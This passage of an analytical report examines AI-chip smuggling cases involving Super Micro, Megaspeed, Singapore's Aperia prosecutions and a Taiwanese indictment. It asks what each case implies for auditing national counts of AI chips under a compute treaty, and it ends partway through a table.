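A serial number connects a machine to the builder's records. Suppose Super Micro sold Company-1 servers numbered 1 to 100, and an inspector later reads all hundred numbers in a warehouse. This is better evidence than a count, because servers borrowed from another customer would have the wrong numbers. But the inspector has only matched stickers to a list. Sticker 37 might be on an empty case while the original server 37 is running in China.

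Even a genuine sticker on a genuine server would not show how many AI chips are inside, because it identifies only the server, and the chips have their own identifiers. Someone could remove all eight H100s and leave the server and its number in place. To detect that, an inspector would have to open the machine, or switch it on and read the identifiers stored in its components. A treaty could require this or one of several other methods that are stronger than checking stickers.

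Such a test was harder because the inspectors saw the supposed servers in warehouses, where machines sit in boxes without the power and cooling they need to run. The storage was also suspicious. If Company-1 still had the servers it bought in April and May, it had left hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing equipment in boxes until December.

Accounts differ on where the stickers came from. Tom's Hardware reports that workers moved serial numbers from real servers to the replicas. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that workers peeled the stickers from shipping documents. The Justice Department mentions only the boxes and the replicas. By its account, the real servers had left by August, so nobody could have peeled stickers off them in December, although someone might have kept the originals or printed copies.

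Whether the smugglers removed the original stickers or used copies would matter to inspectors in China. If they removed the originals, the diverted servers would be as hard to match to sales records as the relabelled chips in the Gatekeeper case. If they used copies, the same numbers are on servers in China and on replicas in Southeast Asia. Comparing inspection reports from the two countries would expose the duplicates, provided both countries let inspectors in.

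Movable stickers also let one replica stand in for more than one server. The defendants allegedly used some of the August replicas again in December. With new stickers, 500 replicas shown at one site in August and at another in December could pass for 1,000 different servers. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting all of a buyer's sites on the same day, or by putting their own seals on the machines they checked.

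### The pleas and the court dates

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but Constantin (2026) had reported the plea by 10 October in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The Indian Express lists four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the charges that the Justice Department announced in March.

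Sun's plea is the strongest evidence so far that the scheme existed, because he took part in it. It is much weaker evidence of the scheme's size, since neither EconoTimes nor The Indian Express reports how many servers he admitted diverting.

According to EconoTimes, Sun's agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The Justice Department says the defendants used encrypted messages to discuss how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China they should go. If those messages are reasonably complete, they record the shipments more accurately than the official records do, and Sun could help interpret them. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

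Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. His court date has moved at least once. Tom's Hardware expected the trial to start on 2 November 2026. Patel reports a postponement to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. EconoTimes, the most recent of the three, reports that he is due in court on 3 May 2027 but does not say whether the trial begins that day. Sun's plea does not bind Liaw, whose lawyers can challenge Sun's account if Sun testifies.

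Prosecutors say that Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. The Justice Department called him a fugitive on the day of the arrests, and in October UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, relaying the Taipei Times, reported that he had still not appeared in court. Two news reports that contradict this are probably mistaken. The Stack's *Super Micro exec arrested for inappropriate hairdryer use* says police arrested him along with the others, and Bloomberg wrote in May that he had pleaded not guilty.

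### Super Micro's position

Super Micro presents itself as deceived by its own people. In its first response, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), it noted that it was not a defendant. The Stack quotes the company as saying that the alleged conduct went against its policies and that it has a "robust compliance program". Super Micro put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, and Liaw later left the company. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said in May that nobody at Super Micro had been involved except the people in the indictment.

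The independent directors hired a law firm and a consultancy to investigate. According to UA.News, Super Micro said in August 2026 that the review had found its current senior management did not know about the alleged scheme. The company commissioned the review itself, and a finding about "current" management does not cover Liaw. But the holds and audits described in the indictment support part of Super Micro's account, since its compliance staff repeatedly tried to check Company-1.

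Authorities in Taiwan and Singapore are also looking at the company's sales. *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Taiwanese court detained two employees in a separate smuggling investigation. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November 2026 that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation to its inquiry. The company told Mint that it had been responsive to the Singaporean authorities.

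Whether senior managers knew makes little difference to a count of the servers. Super Micro's factory records of what it built, including models and serial numbers, are probably reliable, because the company needed them to pay suppliers and honour warranties. But its records of who was using the servers depended on Company-1 and on the employees who handled the account.

### What a later count would have recorded

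If the allegations are true, every record that places the servers with Company-1 after delivery is wrong. An auditor who opened the company's file in 2030 without having heard of the investigation would still find that the records agree with each other. The purchase orders show that Company-1 bought the servers, and the delivery papers show that they reached Southeast Asia, which prosecutors accept. The leases show that it had space to run them, and the report of August 2025 shows that Super Micro's own staff visited and counted 2,107.

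Agreement between records is persuasive when the people who produced them could not have coordinated. Suppose a false entry has a one-in-two chance of passing each of three checks: a review of the sale, a review of the leases and a visit to the site. If the checks are independent, it has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three. But if the same group writes the sales papers, forges the leases and prepares the warehouse, anyone able to defeat the first check can probably defeat the others. The false entry could then have close to a one-in-two chance of passing all three, though three passed checks would reassure the auditor more than one.

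The August count could do more harm than the paperwork, because an auditor with limited time would check unverified entries instead of Company-1's. If all 2,107 servers were replicas, the count for the buyer's country would include 16,856 chips that were no longer there, all marked as inspected. Each listed model has at least the capacity of an H100, so the chips missing from China's count could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours.

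If the court accepts the prosecution's account, an auditor who knows about the case can subtract those 2,107 servers from the count for the buyer's country. The auditor can use Super Micro's factory records to establish which chips the servers held. Adding them to China's count requires evidence that they arrived there, which could come from the logistics firm's delivery records or the defendants' messages about destinations in China.

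## The Megaspeed case and the chips a site count did not find

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors rely on messages and camera footage. The main public evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, is that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Both numbers come from press reporting. US prosecutors are running a criminal investigation but had announced no charges by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

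### A new company with billions to spend

Megaspeed started as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state-backed investors. It took its present name in 2023 and began buying Nvidia chips in very large quantities. By mid-2024 its head, Alice Huang, had committed to spending $2 billion on them over the next year, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days and that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

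Megaspeed rented computing capacity to Chinese companies, and its main customer and financial backer was Alibaba, according to *The most glaring contradiction in Jensen Huang's testimony* (Swanson, 2026). The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* quotes an unnamed source who said that Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in Southeast Asia and took some of their assets as security in return.

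This arrangement could lawfully explain a young company's enormous orders, since the export controls then mostly allowed such rentals. A customer that had paid billions in advance would also probably notice if a third of the machines were missing. Apex's bills could therefore show how many chips were actually running, and its security agreements might list the machines. But the $4.2 billion went to several companies, so the total can't be used to work out how many of Megaspeed's chips Apex was using.

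### 136,000 imported, 86,000 catalogued

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling to China, quotes Bloomberg's figures. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed-owned servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the imports.

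The two import figures imply an average price of about $33,800 a chip, close to the $35,250 in the Earthmade order. At that average, the 50,000 chips would have cost about $1.7 billion. Epoch AI puts their capacity at about 111,000 H100e, assuming that 80 per cent were B200s. If the rest were H100s, the ratio used above for the Super Micro servers gives about 101,000 H100e. Both estimates exceed the 91,000 H100e estimated for everything that Company-1 might have bought from Super Micro.

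In the Megaspeed case, an auditor can compare the number of chips bought with the number found, and can spot a problem without an intercepted email or a seized phone. The comparison also gives the number of chips that apparently stayed at their documented location, a figure smuggling indictments seldom include. None of the US prosecutions allows the same comparison. Super Micro's inspectors counted 2,107 supposed servers at Company-1, but only the dollar total of the buyer's purchases is public. In the Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa cases, there is no public count from a buyer's data centre.

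But the subtraction only works if both numbers cover the same chips, places and dates, and they may not. The import total runs to November 2025, while Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, after a visit to its data centres in Malaysia. If the 86,000 comes from visits made by then, it leaves out anything that arrived later. Megaspeed could still have received servers from other suppliers. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* describes shipping records that show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, some of it from a unit of the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte.

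Some of the chips may also be in another country. Epoch AI places the shortfall at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres, but the company also has subsidiaries in Thailand, Indonesia, the United States and Australia, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. If Megaspeed imported chips into Malaysia and later installed them in Indonesia, the chip counts for those two countries might be wrong, but the count for China would be right.

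Moving servers between subsidiaries could also inflate the import total. If 1,000 eight-chip servers entered Malaysia and then went on to Indonesia, customs records would show 16,000 imported chips, although only 8,000 existed. The import total could also exceed Nvidia's figure because that figure covers servers that Megaspeed owned. It would leave out machines that Megaspeed had imported for another company or had lawfully resold in the region.

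The unlawful explanation is that Megaspeed, or someone with access to its servers, sent the uncounted chips to China. In that case the number sent could exceed 50,000, because the 86,000 counted could include chips that left after Nvidia's visits, as well as replicas or emptied servers that fooled the inspectors.

Suppose that 15,000 of the uncatalogued chips arrived after the visits, 10,000 were in Indonesia and 5,000 were duplicate entries. That would leave 20,000 unexplained. If 5,000 of the catalogued chips had since gone to China, as many as 25,000 could be there. Under other equally plausible assumptions, the number in China could be zero or more than 50,000.

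Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips were diverted. An auditor should likewise list the 50,000 chips as unlocated and not add them to China's count. The auditor also should not subtract them from Malaysia's count until someone has established which country they entered and when Nvidia did its count.

### The official investigations

The US government confirmed its investigation of Megaspeed in November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang (no relation). Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026) draws its chronology from a joint statement the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November.

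| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an inquiry into possible export violations by Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | It asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Federal agents make an in-person check at the company and interview Alice Huang; Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

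The request for "indirect" sales matters because Nvidia's own invoices would not list every chip Megaspeed bought. Megaspeed reportedly bought from Aivres, a server builder, as well as from Nvidia. To work out how many chips Megaspeed should have, investigators would need to combine Nvidia's invoices with the builders' sales without counting any chip twice. They may well have done so, but press accounts of the joint statement give no number of chips. The accounts also don't say what the agents found in June 2025, or whether the check covered the data centres in Malaysia or only premises in Singapore. The statement therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the gap Bloomberg reported.

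The investigation may also have lost time. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times account based on unnamed sources. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents to say that a senior official in their department had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet him. Some officials feared that the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Any pause makes a count harder, because people can move or resell servers while nobody is checking.

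Singapore has not announced any findings about where the chips went. Its police said in October 2025 that they were investigating suspected breaches of domestic law, and the Home Affairs Ministry said a year later that the investigation was continuing. Public Trust Tracker notes that Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and said it received little.

Malaysia's inquiry is more directly useful for counting the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysian officials are examining whether a Megaspeed subsidiary exported the AI hardware it had imported. Malaysian customs files could quickly explain part of the gap if any exports were lawful and accurately described.

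On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence to send them goods covered by US export controls, and that officials will refuse applications by default. Deutscher (2026), in *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions*, reports that trade experts criticised the department for leaving out a clause that usually extends such restrictions to lower-end graphics cards and memory chips.

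The department based the listings on a risk that chips would reach unauthorised users, a much lower standard than proof that they had. Alibaba called Apex's listing an error and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The Entity List action should reduce Megaspeed's future imports, but it is no reason for an auditor to change the entry for any chip already delivered.

### What Nvidia counted

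When The New York Times first wrote about Megaspeed in October 2025, Nvidia replied that it had visited the company's sites several times and had confirmed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips, Swanson reports. On 29 October 2026 Jensen Huang went further, telling Bloomberg that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its chips and "counted every one", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

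On 1 December two House committees questioned him behind closed doors for about 11 hours. According to a summary from the Foreign Affairs Committee, he did not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how much it had earned from them. He also did not recall or know what checks Nvidia had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling to it. The committee had not released a transcript when these reports appeared, so the public had only his prepared testimony and lawmakers' accounts of the rest.

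Many in Washington thought that counting every chip contradicted not knowing how many there were. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, said Huang must have expected the question, since Congress most needed to know the number sold.

Both statements could be true, because Nvidia's staff could have counted every chip they found at Megaspeed without knowing how many Megaspeed had bought. But that count could not have shown whether any chips were missing, since inspectors who found 86,000 chips would get the same result whether Megaspeed had bought 86,000 or 136,000. They would have to compare the count with purchases to find a gap, and Huang's reported answers gave Congress no purchase figure. Nvidia should be able to find at least its direct sales in its own accounts, even if Huang does not remember them.

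Two days later Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. He said Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence to support the claims of diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. But some of the equipment was still in boxes, uninstalled, and Megaspeed appeared unwilling to let Nvidia inspect some of the boxes. Teter stopped the shipments when he learned of this. Huang said he heard about the decision only later, and could not say when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department.

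The closed boxes weaken the finding of "no evidence" of diversion, because a visitor who cannot open a box also has little evidence that the chips are inside. It could hold replicas like those alleged at Company-1. If Nvidia included closed boxes in the 86,000, the true number of chips at the sites could be lower. If it left them out, some of the missing 50,000 may have been at the sites. Neither Huang's reported testimony nor the Bloomberg figures show whether Nvidia counted the closed boxes.

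Huang also told senators that the supply chain was vast and had "all sorts of leakages". Nvidia requires its direct customers to follow the export rules but can see very little after they resell the systems, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. Many servers do reach their users through resale, but this explanation is less persuasive for Megaspeed, since Nvidia reportedly sold to the company directly and Nvidia staff had been inside the data centres.

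Lawmakers disagreed about how much Huang had conceded. Hardwareluxx's *Jensen Huang vor dem US-Kongress* reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The Republican majority said only that Huang had referred to reports of smuggling and had not disputed them. Neither account includes an admission about Megaspeed, and Huang said in his prepared testimony that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had not diverted chips to China.

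### Megaspeed's census and its owners

Megaspeed says that US and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia all inspected or reviewed its operations and found no evidence of illicit transfers. It first said this in December 2025, in response to Bloomberg's reporting, and reposted the statement in November 2026. The US authorities have not publicly cleared the company, and a week after the repost they confirmed that they were still investigating it.

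On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed's chairman, James Tan, announced that a US law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of the company's chips and independently verify its compliance with the export controls. Megaspeed hired the firm, so outsiders will want to see how it conducted the census. But the company can give the lawyers access to every site, box and contract, which no foreign inspector has had.

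The result will depend largely on which records the lawyers start with. If they start with Megaspeed's own inventory, they could find every listed machine and still miss 50,000 chips that were never on the list. They would do better to start with the suppliers' sales and serial numbers, then require for each chip either the chip itself or a document showing that it was sold, returned or destroyed. To resolve the gap Bloomberg reported, they would also have to publish the number bought, the number found and the date of the count. Even a complete count would show only what Megaspeed had at the end of 2026, not whether a missing server had gone to China in 2024 or to another Malaysian data centre the month before the count.

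The company's ownership is also hard to establish. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) examined its corporate records and found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. C4ADS also repeats the $4.6 billion import figure, but takes it from press reports, so it is not a second source.

Ownership could decide whether some of the sales were legal. Selling chips to Megaspeed without a licence might have been unlawful if its real headquarters were in China, even if no chip ever left Malaysia. Ownership would not change how many chips are in each country, but inspectors counting them need to know who can order servers to be moved and who can vouch for an inventory.

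The company register may not show inspectors who runs a business. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, Alice Huang left Megaspeed on 10 November 2023, the day Tan became a director. The company says she left in August 2025, and federal agents interviewed her there that June. She probably gave up her board seat but stayed on as an executive, so an inspector who relied on the list of directors would have missed her.

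### The servers in Shanghai

At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Megaspeed's chips were now reportedly appearing in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). There is good evidence that restricted Nvidia chips are at a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed, but much weaker evidence that they came from Megaspeed.

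Bloomberg found the chips in loan documents, IBTimes UK reports. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged an Nvidia GB300 rack, which contains 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a 96-million-yuan loan. The filing placed the rack at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai, and gave a serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had built the rack.

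The Shanghai project has links to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware to the site. Shuoyao says it is a service provider to Megaspeed, and Alice Huang has ties to investors in the project. In 2024 Megaspeed also showed investors an artist's image of the project as its largest data centre, without naming the country.

Gigabyte then used its own records to trace the serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026) reports Gigabyte as saying that the customer was not among the seven companies on the Entity List, which include Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiaries. NewsBricks is a minor site, and its report needs confirmation. If it is right,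 the rack was probably never among Megaspeed's 136,000 imports, and its 72 chips would be an additional error in Malaysia's count and would not explain any of the gap.

Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the same site, disclosed 32 servers with restricted H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, so nobody can trace them in the same way. In May 2025, Kezhan received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis". That is about $344,000 for each of the 32 servers, a plausible price for an H200 server given that Earthmade paid $282,000 for an H100 server. The shipment may have contained those servers, but the price match could be a coincidence, and the reported documents do not connect the shipment to Megaspeed.

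The 32 servers would hold 256 H200s at eight chips each. The rack's 72 chips would bring the total to 328, less than 1 per cent of the 50,000. Kezhan also listed a server with Blackwell chips, which would add a few more.

Reuters found a larger total in Chinese central bank records. Companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to raise money, and much of it was at the Shanghai site. At Megaspeed's average import price, $270 million would buy about 8,000 chips. The true number could be far lower, because lenders' figures may have little to do with import prices. Shuoyao's loan was about $14 million, or $194,000 for each chip in the rack. At that rate, $270 million would represent only about 1,400 chips. Even if there were 8,000 and all of them came from Megaspeed, 42,000 of the chips missing from Nvidia's site count would still be unaccounted for.

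## Cases brought in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Many of the servers in the American cases went through Southeast Asia, where US investigators can't easily get customs and company files. Local governments can, but they don't enforce US export law. Singapore's home affairs minister told Parliament in April 2026 that the country investigates only breaches of its own laws, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry takes the same position. Police in either country therefore need a local offence, such as lying to a supplier, making a false customs declaration or exporting goods without a local permit. Prosecutors in Taiwan have used the offences of forgery and breach of trust.

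The choice of offence affects which facts become public. Prosecutors in a US export case have to show what the goods were and where they were going, while those in a Singapore fraud case have to show that a buyer lied to a supplier. Suppose a Singapore company promises Dell that it will run 100 servers itself and then resells them all. The lie is the same whether the servers end up in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai, so prosecutors could win without establishing the final destination or the chip model. An auditor would learn from the conviction that the sale papers named a false end user, but not which country's chip count to raise.

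### Li Ming and Aperia

On 26 February 2025, Singapore authorities raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. They also seized documents and electronic records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. Prosecutors charged three people the next day and have since charged two more people and six companies.

The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He did not know whether the servers had stayed there, and said only that they "may contain" Nvidia chips. He said an anonymous tip, not a foreign government, had prompted the investigation. None of the reported charges identifies the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as the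 customer, despite the headline in Tom's Hardware.

Most of the charges concern the Aperia Group, three companies whose chief executive was Alan Wei. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that Wei and two colleagues told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life, and allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that this company would keep the servers and lease them to others. The table lists the charges as they stood in November 2026.

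| Defendant | Role | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Aperia's chief executive | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim and Aaron Woon | Aperia's finance and sales chiefs | 8 of fraud and 1 of money laundering each |
| Three Aperia companies | Supposed end users | 8 of fraud in total |
| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 3 of other offences |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Supposed end user | 2 of fraud |
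| Shi Bingzhe | Senior officer of two companies that bought from Aperia | 41 of money laundering |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Shi's companies | 6 and 35 of money laundering |

More charges could follow. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) reports an investigation into 22 individuals and companies, twice as many as prosecutors have charged. Li's other charges suggest that he used companies besides Luxuriate Your Life. Police accuse him of helping someone gain unauthorised access to another company's bank account, and of helping a director of another company neglect his duties. An auditor who searched suppliers' files only for Luxuriate Your Life could miss any purchases made through those firms.

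Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, their lawyers said the deals had to comply with the rules of several countries and asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" of the time. The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for 14 August 2026. ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Li was on bail in November and that his case was continuing. Prosecutors allege that his servers went to Malaysia and then to a third destination they have not identified.

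The trials may not settle whether Singapore's customs files are accurate. In March 2025 Shanmugam said that companies might have given Singapore's agencies false information about the servers' final destination. But the fraud charges that prosecutors eventually brought concern statements made to the suppliers. If the court convicts Wei, an auditor will have good reason to distrust Aperia's customs declarations as well, but the court will not have ruled on whether they were accurate.

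### What the Singapore figures measure

Epoch AI attributes about 5,600 H100s to Li and about 10,000 to Aperia. It probably calculated these figures from sums of money rather than from counts of chips, because its table values Li's chips at $140 million and Aperia's at $250 million, exactly $25,000 a chip in both cases. At the Earthmade price of about $35,250, the same money would buy roughly 4,000 and 7,100 H100s, reducing the total from 15,600 to 11,100. In their statements, the police did not give the number of chips or identify them as H100s.

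Some of these chips may appear elsewhere in Epoch AI's table. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Li took part in major decisions at Megaspeed, according to ETV Bharat. The charges against him do not name Megaspeed, and the reported link does not show that any of his servers went to the company. But if some did, and their chips were among the 50,000 missing from Nvidia's site count, adding Li's chips to Megaspeed's would count those chips twice.

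Even without any smuggling, an auditor who treated billing addresses as locations would also count at least ten times too much hardware in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* notes that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, while the government said that goods delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia put the share at less than 2 per cent and said that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing. Using delivery addresses would correct most of the error, but not the entries for Aperia's servers, which passed through Singapore before going to Malaysia.

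### The 917 servers

On 13 November 2026, Singapore's police charged Shi Bingzhe and two companies under Singapore law over 917 servers. The servers in the wider case went to Malaysia. According to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026), Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought the servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global.

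Police allege that Aperia obtained the servers by deceiving its suppliers, which would make the servers the proceeds of a crime. Anyone who bought them with reasonable grounds to believe this could be guilty of money laundering. Shi faces one charge for each purchase, and each charge carries a maximum of ten years in prison. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that his lawyer said he was cooperating with the investigation. The next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

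These charges are more useful than the earlier ones for counting servers. The police published a number of servers for the first time, probably because a charge of acquiring criminal property, unlike a fraud charge, has to identify the property. The police also identified the next buyers in the chain, so an auditor can now follow 917 servers from the suppliers to Aperia and then to Shi's companies, though not to a data centre.

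The number of AI chips in the 917 servers is much less certain. At eight chips each, they would hold 7,336. But Fakti reports a total value of just over US$100 million, or about $109,000 a server, whereas Earthmade paid about $282,000 for an H100 server. At Earthmade's price, $100 million would have bought only about 355 H100 servers, with roughly 2,800 chips. Many of the 917 therefore probably held older chips, fewer chips or no AI chips. The authorities have not claimed that every server had Nvidia chips. The reported value may also leave out part of what Shi's companies paid, so the suppliers' model numbers would be a much better basis for a count than the price.

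The 917 servers probably overlap with Epoch AI's figure of 10,000 H100s for Aperia, because Aperia sold them during the same period, so the two figures should not be added together. Aperia may well have sold other servers too. Police say that Wei received about S$41 million (US$32 million) in criminal proceeds, most of which he allegedly spent on a house. If all of it was profit, the margin would be very high on sales of $100 million but more believable, at about 13 per cent, on Epoch AI's figure of $250 million.

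### Malaysia's export permits

Malaysia could help establish where the servers went next, but until July 2025 it required no specific permit to send US-made AI chips abroad. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reports that on 14 July the trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit any high-performance US-made AI chips.

The legal basis may be narrower than that description. The ministry used section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on the country's control list. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, the section applies when someone knows or reasonably believes that such goods may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The Star adds that exporters who know of or suspect misuse must notify the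 authorities at least 30 days in advance. An exporter might argue that chips for an ordinary commercial data centre raise no such suspicion. If exporters acted on that reading, the permit files would omit some shipments the ministry intended to cover.

Timing is a bigger problem for a count that reaches back several years. The Earthmade shipments were made in 2023 and 2024, and Aperia's alleged deception ended in February 2025. Both came before Malaysia's permit rule took effect, so Malaysia has no permits for them, though it should have ordinary customs declarations. Permit files should show lawful exports since then, but a smuggler who calls servers "storage chassis", as on the $11 million shipment to Shanghai, might not apply for a permit.

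Importing AI chips into Malaysia still requires no permit. To estimate how many remain in the country, an auditor would have to count arrivals from customs declarations and subtract the departures recorded in declarations or permits. Suppose declarations show 1,000 servers arriving in 2024 and permits show 300 leaving in 2026. According to these records, 700 would still be in Malaysia. But if another 200 had left early in 2025 under a false description, and 100 more later without a permit, only 400 would remain.

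The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. The ministry visits data centres but has warned against treating those visits as clearance. After Megaspeed cited Malaysian inspections in its defence, the ministry replied that it had never cleared the company and that the visits were part of regular monitoring, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Before accepting a visit as evidence that the chips were there, an auditor should therefore ask what the inspectors counted.

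Malaysia has been investigating the Singapore servers since March 2025. Its trade minister said that month that the police, customs and the communications regulator were involved, according to CNA's *Malaysia probes alleged Nvidia chips moved from Singapore*. He had no information then that data centres were not using the chips they were supposed to have. No Malaysian charges have been reported.

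### The Keelung indictment

Taiwan's prosecutors have published a much fuller account of the servers in their case. CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) reports that on 24 August 2026 the prosecutors' office in Keelung, a northern port city, charged nine people over exports of Super Micro servers to China. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, a Bloomberg report, gives the details, which come from the indictment and from unnamed people who identified the parties. Bloomberg has not independently confirmed the account.

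The defendants include two senior Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager surnamed Chang, who is not the Super Micro manager charged in Manhattan. Prosecutors want the Nvidia manager sentenced to five years in prison for forgery and breach of trust. They have not accused Nvidia or Super Micro as companies.

In February 2025, according to the indictment, two executives of the Taiwanese company Flying Tiger set up a firm in Japan as a transit point. They got Flying Tiger onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers by means that prosecutors have not identified. They then needed to show that the company had somewhere to run the servers. People at Super Micro, at a reseller and at the data centre operator Chief Telecom allegedly helped them make it appear that Flying Tiger had leased enough space at Chief Telecom's site.

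Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary required its own staff and Nvidia's to carry out checks, including a visit for any order of eight or more servers. In September the Nvidia manager and one of the Super Micro defendants took colleagues who did not know about the scheme to the data centre. The two allegedly hid the lack of leased space, and the manager then told Nvidia's executives that the inspection was complete. Super Micro agreed to sell 130 servers with B300 chips to Flying Tiger.

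The files of two companies would appear to support the sale, but both relied on the same inspection. In the Manhattan case, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with replicas after the real servers had left. In Taiwan, the inspectors came before the sale, so there were no servers to count. Their report could show at most that a building had room for the equipment, so it would not be evidence that the servers were later installed there.

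| Servers | Exporter | Alleged route |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Flying Tiger | Some directly to China, the rest through Indonesia |
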